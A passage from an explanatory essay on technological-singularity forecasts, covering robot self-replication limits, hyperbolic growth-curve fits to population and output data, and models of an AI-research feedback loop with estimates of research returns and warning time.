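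Factories also need far higher reliability than most of these tests measure. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* notes that humanoids must compete with conventional automation on speed, energy use, maintenance costs and consistency. A robot that succeeds 97% of the time and handles one part a minute fails about 14 times in an eight-hour shift. If a person has to fix each failure, the robot still depends on human labour. A 20-step process with the same success rate at each step would finish without a failure only 54% of the time.

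The main explanation for the slow progress is a shortage of data. Language models learned from a huge amount of existing text, but no comparable archive of robot movements exists. Developers have to pay people to steer robots, or use simulations and videos. Epoch AI finds early evidence that broad training reduces this problem. Every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a model trained on varied data and adapts it to the task. In tests by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, such a model learned new tasks from a fraction of the demonstrations usually needed.

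Sales of robots could also help supply the data. If 50,000 humanoids each recorded eight hours a day for 250 days, they would produce 100 million hours a year, over four million times what the Qwen model's developers recorded for its real-world tasks. How much the robots would learn depends on what the recordings show, since hours of dancing in a theme park would teach a robot little about wiring a car.

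### Materials, energy and building time

The robots themselves would need little material. At 70 kilograms each, 3.5 billion of them would weigh about 245 million tonnes, roughly seven weeks of world steel production. The mines, factories and power stations around them would need much more. Binder replies that the earth has enough minerals for a far larger economy and that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher costs would hardly slow growth. He expects only oil to run short. This is a good reason to think materials would not run out, but a weaker one to rule out delays. A new mine often takes more than a decade to open, and robots need magnets made from rare-earth metals, most of which China refines.

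Energy limits the speed of growth more directly. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory first has to collect the energy needed to build its copy. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy it took to make. The number of panels could double about every eight months if all their power went into making more panels, or about every 17 months if half went to robots and buildings. Binder reaches a similar result for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, with a doubling time closer to two years than one. These energy limits still allow rapid doubling, but they make doubling times of weeks very hard to reach with present solar technology.

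Building time matters most for chips, because a new plant takes years to build. Growth can still be fast if each plant makes enough for several new ones. If a plant took two years to build and supported three more, capacity would quadruple in two years, which is one doubling a year. But each round would still take two years. Toby Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a loop with a fixed time per round can never reach infinity in a finite time, however much it gains each round. In the last row of the table above, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, which is possible only if the time to build a factory shrinks towards zero.

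Forethought replies that AI would shorten the delays, and notes that a population of fruit flies can double in about a day, which also doubles the number of brains. It concedes that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs as a chip can, and that flexible computing power may take longer to produce. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Binder suggests building cheap, disposable infrastructure as a nearer-term remedy, since there is little reason to wait for a building that will last fifty years when output doubles every year or two.

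No one has yet timed a full cycle of robots producing more robots. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used robots to assemble robots for more than twenty years, but its suppliers make the chips and steel, and people built the plant.

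## Growth curves that reach infinity on a fixed date

Some forecasters apply the accelerating growth imagined for self-copying robots to the whole of human history. They fit a curve to centuries or millennia of data on population, economic output or great inventions, and calculate the date on which the curve reaches infinity. This method needs no threshold, but it depends on choosing the right equation, and several very different equations can fit the same data.

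### Four equations

In each equation below, A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is the amount it gains per year, and k is a constant. The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A.

| Curve | Equation | Growth rate as A rises | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | Stays the same | Grows for ever, finite at every date |
| Doubly exponential | dA/dt = kA log A | Rises slowly | Grows ever faster, finite at every date |
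| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = kA^p, with p above 1 | Rises faster | Infinite on a fixed date |
| Logistic | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) | Falls towards zero | Levels off at the ceiling K |

Kurzweil preferred the doubly exponential curve, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, credits the curve to Moravec as well and notes that it never produces a finite-time singularity. The curve fits Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time of computing power per dollar fell from three years in 1900 to one year in 2005. If the growth rate kept tripling every 105 years, the doubling time would be about eight months in 2045. Kurzweil's chart requires faster growth, with a doubling every five months on average from the early 2030s.

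The hyperbolic curve goes to infinity because each doubling takes less time than the one before. To find the date, divide both sides of the equation by A^p and integrate from a starting value A₀. The result is

A^−(p−1) = A₀^−(p−1) − (p−1)kt.

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero after

T = 1/((p−1)kA₀^(p−1)) years.

At that moment A^−(p−1) is also zero, which is possible only if A is infinite. Since kA₀^(p−1) is the growth rate at the start, the time left from then is 1 divided by the product of (p−1) and that rate. A quantity now growing by 2% a year will reach infinity in 50 years if p is 2, in 100 years if p is 1.5 and in 500 years if p is 1.1. When p is 2, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, and all the doublings together take 50 years.

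### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

*Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science* in November 1960, is the best-known forecast of this kind. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, began with the logistic curve. It describes populations such as fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which grow more slowly as their numbers rise because they compete for limited food. They suggested that a larger human population would instead be better at overcoming nature, because people can communicate and cooperate. They therefore made the growth rate rise with the size of the population, which gives a hyperbolic curve.

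They collected 24 independent estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and found the best fit by least squares, the method that minimises the squared distances between curve and data. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the notation above, p is about 2.01. The curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average. The fraction 0.87 falls in mid-November, and IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The stated uncertainty was 5.5 years either way, so nobody could have calculated the day.

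Their formula also gave plausible populations for the distant past, such as about 200,000 people a million years ago. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But it placed the first human being 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

The next table compares the formula with the actual population:

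| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

World population stayed above the curve for more than thirty years. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* notes that it was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the date, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that it began to fall behind around 1993. The formula gave about 62 trillion people for 12 November 2026, or one for every two square metres of land, while the actual population was a little over eight billion.

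The growth rate fell below the curve long before the total population did. On this curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.5% in 1960, 2% in 1977 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and was below the curve's rate by the late 1970s. The total population was still above the curve then, and took almost twenty years to fall below it.

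The forecast failed because birth rates fell. Von Foerster and his colleagues expected people to keep finding ways to feed themselves, and people mostly did. But the formula also assumed that this success would keep producing faster population growth, and as countries grew richer, couples had fewer children. In 1960 von Foerster's group estimated that holding the population steady would mean halving the birth rate, and thought this would need a deliberate system of control, which they named a "peoplo-stat". The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, in most countries without any such system. The population is still growing because death rates have also fallen and earlier growth left many people of childbearing age.

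### Johansen and Sornette's forecast of 2052

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette returned to the idea when the slowdown was already visible. Their paper, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), used population estimates for the years 0 to 1998, world output over the same period, the Dow Jones share index from 1790 and several other share indices. All of them had grown faster than an exponential, so each curved upwards on a logarithmic chart.

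The date when the curves would reach infinity was much harder to estimate. When Johansen and Sornette tried to fit the hyperbolic curve directly, they found many solutions with very different dates and almost equal errors. They then fixed the date in advance and checked how well the rest of the curve fitted. The population data were compatible with 2030, 2040 or 2050, with the later dates fitting recent centuries better and the earlier dates fitting ancient ones better. When they let the date vary, the fit gave 2078 for the population and 2067 or 2068 for the two main share indices.

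To narrow the range, Johansen and Sornette added waves to the curve. The waves get shorter as the date approaches, in proportion to the time left, much as price swings speed up before some stock-market crashes. With seven adjustable numbers, the new curve's best fit to the population data gave 2056, with a second solution at 2079. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, most of them made by removing a few points from the beginning or the end. The results from seven versions agreed reasonably well and gave the published forecast of 2052, plus or minus 10 years. The eighth version, which stopped at 1970, gave a clearly different result.

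Johansen and Sornette's fit to the Dow Jones index gave 2053, and they considered the agreement with the population date remarkable. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula for the index had even more adjustable parameters and they discarded most of the solutions. The discarded solutions had parameters outside ranges they had set mainly from earlier crashes. Five solutions passed, and the best gave 2053. The same fit implied that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024 and began 2026 at about 48,000.

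Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970, but argued that real systems never reach infinity, because friction and limited size round off the curve as the date approaches. A coin spinning on a table, for example, turns faster and faster as it settles, until air resistance and contact with the surface stop it. On this view the date marks a change to a different kind of growth, and the slowdown is a sign that the change has begun. This is a reasonable account of how such curves behave in physics, but it makes the forecast very hard to refute, since both faster and slower growth can be taken as support. The date also loses most of its interest for singularity forecasters, because the change could be towards stagnation.

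### Twelve thousand years of world output

Population stopped following a hyperbolic curve, but economic output might still follow one, because people can become richer without becoming more numerous. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy tested this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the most careful statistical study in this literature, which estimated world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series begins with 4 million people living on about $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion. Nobody measured output in the Stone Age, but until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so population estimates give a rough idea of output.

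Roodman's model adds random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, which lets him treat real history as one of many possible histories. In some simulated histories, growth takes off thousands of years earlier than it did, and in others much later. The shocks also give the forecast a proper range of uncertainty, which von Foerster's method did not provide. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman estimates that the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That makes p about 1.55. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

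In simulations that start from 2019 output, the median date at which the economy reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible, but the chance of avoiding it came out at 1 in 10^69. These figures account for the randomness of history and the difficulty of estimating the model's parameters, but not for the main uncertainty, which is whether the equation is right.

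Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data up to a given year and checking how well it forecast the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the simulations, so the industrial revolution was a bigger break with the past than the model allows. All four figures since 1990 fell on the low side of the forecasts. The formula for the time to infinity implies that, with p at 1.55 and 28 years left in 2019, the world economy should have been growing by about 6.5% a year. It had doubled since 2000, growing by 3.7% a year. At that rate and with the same p, infinity would be 49 years away, in about 2068. The date therefore depends heavily on whether the forecaster starts from the size of the economy, as Roodman does, or from its recent growth rate.

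The equation has a basis in economic theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it invests enough to double everything except technology, output doubles, as if there were a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles too, output doubles again, to four. Suppose the next generation can then add four units to each input, raising each from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, each input grows from 6 to 42 and output rises 49-fold. Growth speeds up because everyone can use the same idea at once, while only a few people can use the same machine.

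The standard growth models that economists have used since the 1950s avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate. Robert Solow, who developed the most influential of them, joked that saying a quantity will eventually exceed any bound is different from saying it will do so "before Christmas". Roodman replies that these models produce steady growth only because economists assume it. But output per person in the United States has grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year, and his equation does not explain why.

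Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for both periods. For most of history, more output meant more surviving children, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. Falling birth rates broke the first link, and growth in the countries with the most advanced technology has since been steady for about 150 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument and adds that Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of world growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. If this explanation is right, Roodman's 2047 date applies to a world in which richer people still have more children, and his forecast shares von Foerster's error. This feedback could resume if machines replaced the missing people, but the historical data cannot show whether or when that will happen.

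Roodman concludes that the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He does not expect infinite output or treat 2047 as a prediction. When he added natural resources to a version of the model, the simulated economy grew explosively, used up the resources and then collapsed.

The same kind of data can also fit a curve that does not reach infinity in finite time. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of world output as the sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing over a hundred times as fast as the last. He suggested that the next stage could double output in days. In his model, output could become infinite in finite time only through an endless series of such stages, and three are a small sample from which to predict a fourth.

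### Kurzweil's milestones and Modis's objection

Kurzweil's chart of milestones, on which the shrinking gaps between great events form a straight line, applies similar reasoning to history as a whole.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives an equation for such a list, in which milestones arrive at a rate of 2.054/(2029 − t) a year, where t is the calendar year. That is one every 49 years in 1929, one every five years in 2019 and one every six months in 2028. A second list, which concentrates on biological and social change, gives 2027. The two lists cover many of the same events, which makes their agreement less impressive.

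The fit also depends on treating time as continuous. Bellina and his colleagues derive the curve from a model in which inventors combine existing things to make new ones. If the model runs in discrete steps, as inventions actually occur, the number of milestones becomes enormous but never infinite. In his re-analysis of Kurzweil's list, *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Korotayev accepts the date of about 2029 but interprets it as when progress starts to slow down.

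Kurzweil took much of his data from Theodore Modis, a physicist who has become one of his most persistent critics. Modis (2024) describes in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* how he chose 28 milestones from thirteen sources. Each milestone was a cluster of events, and its date was generally the average of their dates. He calculated each milestone's complexity as inversely proportional to the time until the next one. The latest milestone therefore has no complexity value until another occurs, which leaves 27 values and omits the one that matters most to a forecast.

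The choice of events can produce the straight line without any real acceleration. People know more about recent centuries and tend to divide them more finely. Someone who names one great event for each tenfold step back in time will get evenly spaced points on a logarithmic chart, whatever happened in between. In 2005 Kurzweil tried to meet this objection by plotting fifteen lists from different authors and institutions together. Combining lists reduces the effect of any one person's taste but does not remove a bias they all share, and most of the authors were looking back from the late twentieth century. A scholar making such a list in 1500 would probably have found milestones crowded towards 1500. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis also criticises Kurzweil for not checking his data carefully or estimating their uncertainty.

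Modis's other objection is that the growth is logistic. An exponential and a logistic curve fit the 27 values about equally well over most of history, but their forecasts differ. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that the exponential implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. The gaps roughly halve each time, so an infinite number of milestones would have arrived by about 2021. The logistic curve put the next milestone around 2033. Modis saw no milestones in those three earlier years and took this as support for the logistic curve.

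The predicted infinite series of milestones has not arrived, which counts against the exponential. The individual dates are weaker evidence, because a supporter of the theory could name the smartphone for 2008 and the rise of neural networks for 2015, and there is no agreed rule for deciding whether these count. Modis has also revised his own list of milestones. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds AI as the latest one, years earlier than his logistic curve predicted, and finds that the pace of change is now at its peak.

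Kurzweil accepts that every S-curve eventually levels off. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) reports that he sees his disagreement with Modis as being about how long that takes. Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another, but *There will be no singularity* (2011) adds that periods of slow growth separate them. These periods can be short or long, and neither man has a method for predicting their length.

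### S-curves fitted to AI itself

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) apply the chain of S-curves to AI in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* They counted the well-known AI systems built by each year from 1950 to 2023 and fitted the total with the sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of interest in the field. The waves grow fastest at their midpoints, in 1957, 1993 and 2024. They expect the third wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, and conclude that the singularity will not come soon.

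The three-wave curve fits far better than a single exponential or logistic curve. It hardly beats the curve with shortening waves that Johansen and Sornette used, which does have a finite-time singularity. Jin and his colleagues compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, which combines accuracy with the number of adjustable values in the curve. Lower scores are better. The three-wave curve scored 168.55, the curve with a finite-time singularity 168.88 and the exponential 443.68. Statisticians usually regard a difference of less than two as too small to matter. The three-wave curve had a much lower average percentage error, 3% against 15%, but this mostly reflects the small numbers of the early decades. The study is therefore good evidence against one steady exponential, but poor evidence against a finite-time singularity.

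The forecast of a decline is weaker still. The data stop in 2023, when the third wave had reached only about 42% of its ceiling by the study's own estimate, so the slowdown is almost entirely extrapolation. A check on the number of AI papers gave a similar midpoint, but those data also end in 2023. Neither count measures what AI can do. The number of new systems could level off while each system became much more capable, just as the number of aircraft makers fell while aircraft improved. A fourth curve can always be added if a new wave comes, and the first three don't show when that will be.

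### Why early data cannot tell the curves apart

In this example, all four curves start at 100 with an initial growth rate of 2% a year, so they look almost the same at first. The hyperbolic curve has p = 2, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 123 | 125 | 122 |
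| 25 | 165 | 170 | 200 | 162 |
| 40 | 223 | 240 | 500 | 213 |
| 49 | 266 | 298 | 5,000 | 248 |
| 50 | 272 | 306 | infinite | 252 |

After ten years the largest and smallest values differ by less than 3%. Von Foerster's curve differed from the data it was fitted to by 7% on average, so the four curves could not have been told apart using data of that quality. After 25 years the hyperbolic curve is easy to recognise, but it is already halfway to the date when it reaches infinity. The exponential and logistic curves still differ by less than 2%, even though only the logistic curve has a ceiling.

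More data from the same early period hardly help, because the ceiling has so little effect there. A logistic quantity at 1% of its ceiling grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential with the same k, for example at 1.98% a year instead of 2%. Forecasters cannot estimate the ceiling until growth has clearly slowed. Similarly, Kendiukhov points out that each of the other equations can match today's growth rate with some value of k, so forecasters cannot use that rate to tell which equation is right.

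Long historical series cover many doublings, so they seem to avoid this problem, but the process being measured can change over that time. The hyperbolic curve fitted two thousand years of population estimates and failed within decades of its publication.

A better test is to plot the growth rate against the size of the quantity, because the differences show up there first. Exponential growth gives a flat line, logistic growth a falling one, and hyperbolic growth one that rises steeply. The growth rate of world population has been falling since about 1970, while that of output per person in the richest countries has been roughly constant for 150 years. Forecasters can use the same plot to check whether AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, years before any curve comes near infinity.

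## The feedback from AI research to better AI

Machine researchers could restore the feedback that falling birth rates broke, since a company with enough chips can copy them as often as it likes. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked through this possibility in 1985, using computer hardware as his example. If chip speeds start out doubling every two years and machines do all the research behind each doubling, the second doubling takes only one year because the machines then run on chips that are twice as fast. The third takes six months and the fourth takes three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

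Those round numbers are Ord's simplification. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) started from slower progress, with the cost of computing halving every four years, and linked two equations. In the first, the research community grows each year by as many machines as its budget can buy. In the second, the rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Together they give a curve that approaches hyperbolic growth with p = 2. If the yearly budget could buy machines equal to the whole human research community at the starting price, the curve reaches infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21.

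Solomonoff also estimated a date. He guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, which he used to represent the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion at that price and $100 million after forty years of falling prices. If $10 million were spent each year from then on, his equations would reach infinity about 11 years later, in 2036. He thought that infinities of this kind usually show that the equations have stopped being valid, but he expected the machine community to grow at least a hundredfold on the way. The date also assumes that human-level software exists by 2025. Solomonoff allowed between one and fifty years just to develop the general theory of problem solving that he thought such software would need.

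### The research equation

Recent studies concentrate on software, where the feedback is fastest, and hold the stock of computers fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ.

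Here A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0.5, it multiplies the speed by about 1.4. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve.

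While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that needs half as much computing lets the same computers run twice as many researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Writing kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c × k^λ × A^(1+λ−β),

which is the hyperbolic equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research r = λ/β are above 1. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows down.

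Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the same threshold without calculus. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computers run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18. Progress fizzles out because each doubling of the workforce takes longer than the last. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the waits are 2 months, 1.5 months and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The threshold is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before. In terms of r, the number of times software quality doubles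 for each doubling of all the research effort so far, the first case has a value of about 0.6 and the second about 1.7.

Software can improve quickly even if the feedback fizzles. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

The equation assumes that the machine workforce is already large, and some evidence supports this. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens, or word fragments, a day. AI models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day, so OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level AI needs no more computing than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of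 computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software reduced the computing needed.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI did this for computer vision, where the computing needed to train a program to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It used the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort. Eth and Davidson collect that estimate and several others:

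| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard planning method) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure, 4, is the roughest. It is the 28% yearly efficiency gain of the median class of algorithms on large problems, divided by the roughly 7% yearly growth in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates.

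Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range is wholly above 1. They describe their measures of research input and output as very imperfect. They measured effort by counting the people who had published in each field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39.

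The estimate of λ, 1.40, is suspiciously high. In the economic theory that the equation comes from, λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would slow down. This comparison is a little unfair, since a fit that held λ at 1 would also give a different β. But it shows that the case for acceleration depends on two imprecise estimates from noisy data.

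There are also reasons to expect a higher r. The estimates measure how much less computing it takes to train a model to a given level, and omit gains that come after training, such as better instructions and tools. They also omit new abilities. Eth and Davidson think that accounting for each omission could double r, though neither doubling comes from a measurement of r. They put the present value of r at roughly 1 to 4.

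The meaning of A is also unclear. In the derivation, it is the number of researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run, so the equation describes an explosion of labour. Chan and colleagues question the assumption that better training adds to research effort in the same proportion. The error could go either way, because a great many mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Ord adds that even unlimited computing might not produce good results in fields where no program can check the answers.

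### From r to a date

If software quality initially doubles every d months, the hyperbolic formula gives a time to infinity of 1.44 × d / (p − 1) months. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use figures from Chan and colleagues, with p − 1 = 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, to get about 17 months. If p − 1 were 0.1, the result would be about 65 months. Li and colleagues state that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development.

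The clock in this formula starts on the day AI takes over all the research, so nobody can turn the result into a calendar date without a separate forecast of that day. The starting pace is uncertain too:

| p − 1 | Doubling every month at the start | Every 4.5 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 4 months | 17 months | 22 months |
| 0.2 | 7 months | 32 months | 43 months |
| 0.1 | 14 months | 65 months | 87 months |
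| 0 | never | never | never |

Eth and Davidson estimate that the doubling time of AI software was six months in early 2025. They expect it to fall immediately to roughly one or two months when millions of machine researchers arrive. Chan and colleagues leave out this initial jump and start from today's pace.

Chan and colleagues also arrive at 17 months, but for the point when progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start. They assume that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months and that each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, after which a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. Infinitely many such doublings would take 19 months. The continuous formula gives a slightly earlier date because in it progress already speeds up during the first doubling.

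r determines whether progress accelerates, but the date of the singularity depends on the difference between λ and β. If r is 1.39 but λ is 1, then β is 0.72 and p − 1 is 0.28, which increases the time to reach infinity from 17 months to 23.

Li and colleagues also treated r as uncertain, using a probability distribution that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's ranges, from 0.73 to 2.09. It gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median wait is again about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait in these cases is infinite, because the wait grows without limit as r falls toward 1.

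### How long each round takes

The research equation assumes that every small gain goes back into research at once. In practice, the gain has to wait for an experiment, a training run or a new release. Ord calls the length of one full round of improvement the generation time. A fixed generation time rules out a finite-time singularity, as it does for factories that build factories, so the rounds must get shorter for one to occur. Ord proved that the curve reaches infinity on a definite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit.

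Repeated rounds of AI improvement lead to infinite capability by a finite date only if the rounds shorten fast enough. If the first round takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month and so on, about 91,000 rounds fit into the first year, but the total time still grows without limit. Capability therefore stays finite on every date, however fast the gains grow, as long as each gain is finite. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two months, and even a fixed gain per round is enough to make capability infinite by then.

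Li and colleagues found the same barrier when they added a fixed delay to the research equation, so that an improvement enlarges the machine workforce only some months after its discovery. Software quality then stays finite at every date, whatever the value of r, because the workforce during each delay period depends only on earlier software, and a finite workforce makes finite progress. Growth is still very fast. With a delay of three months and r at 1.39, the total number of doublings itself doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. Software that had doubled 10 times, to about a thousand times its starting quality, would reach about a million times that starting quality roughly half a year later and a trillion times roughly half a year after that.

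Training runs are the most obvious source of delay, since the largest can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a run can take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing. Developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one. Eth and Davidson conclude that runs could eventually approach zero length as long as each is somewhat shorter than the last. By Ord's theorem, that condition is too weak for a finite-time singularity, though it is enough for very rapid progress.

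Ord doubts that the time each round of improvement takes can get close to zero. A system can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but improving only the tools soon brings little further gain, and better pretraining takes months. If the rounds reach a minimum length and each still improves software by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential at machine speed. Ord expects growth to start as an exponential at human speed, steepen while the rounds shorten, continue as a much faster exponential and finally level off.

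Nobody knows how high that ceiling is. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, note that friction in natural systems usually turns hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before it approaches infinity. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the ceiling to be just above human level. The first AI able to do all AI research will probably have needed far more computing to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. The hyperbolic curve is still useful despite the ceiling, because AI ability could grow enormously even if the curve fits for only a year or two.

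Ord's result limits what forecasters can learn from rising growth rates. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but the measure would still be finite on every date if the pattern continued. Ord therefore suggests that regulators ask AI companies to report their generation times. He also points out that people could struggle to cope even without any runaway. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress.

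### Random timing and late warning

Research advances through separate discoveries that arrive at unpredictable times, and Li and colleagues built this into the equation. In their model, each improvement arrives after a random wait and raises A by a given percentage, and the average wait gets shorter as software improves. Whether the curve reaches infinity still depends on r being above 1, but the randomness spreads the date over a range. The range is narrow if progress comes in many small steps and very wide if it comes in a few big ones.

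They then asked how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. The observer in their test knows the starting pace, knows exactly what acceleration to look for and sees every improvement as it happens. The last three columns give the number of improvements that this observer needs to keep the chance of error at 5% or less, the average time that has passed by then and the average time left. The calculation uses p − 1 = 0.39 and a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months:

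| Gain from each improvement | Time to infinity, average (5–95% range) | Improvements needed | Time passed | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months (15.5–17.9) | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months (13.4–21.0) | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 19.0 months (9.7–31.9) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 25.2 months (6.9–57.0) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

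The top rows are probably more realistic. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in training efficiency to many incremental changes and only a few to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. In that case, a perfectly informed observer would notice the acceleration with half a year or more to spare. Actual observers see only papers, product releases and incomplete test results. Li and colleagues expect that not knowing the starting pace would by itself raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%, but they have not proved it. But people inside a company can watch things the model leaves out, such as the share of research AI already does.

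The uncertainty about the time left is always the same fraction of the time left, even for someone who knows all the parameters. Li and colleagues conclude from this that, if each improvement doubles software quality, a response that takes twelve months must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. In their example, the doubling time is already down to 4.5 months when full automation begins, so the response would have to start before then.

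Developers could also deliberately weaken the feedback by assigning machine researchers to other work, such as safety. In the version without randomness, permanently moving half of them would lengthen the 17 months to about 44, but the curve would still go to infinity. It would become an ordinary exponential only if the diverted share kept rising, reaching 47% when software is ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

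### Whether computing power limits the loop

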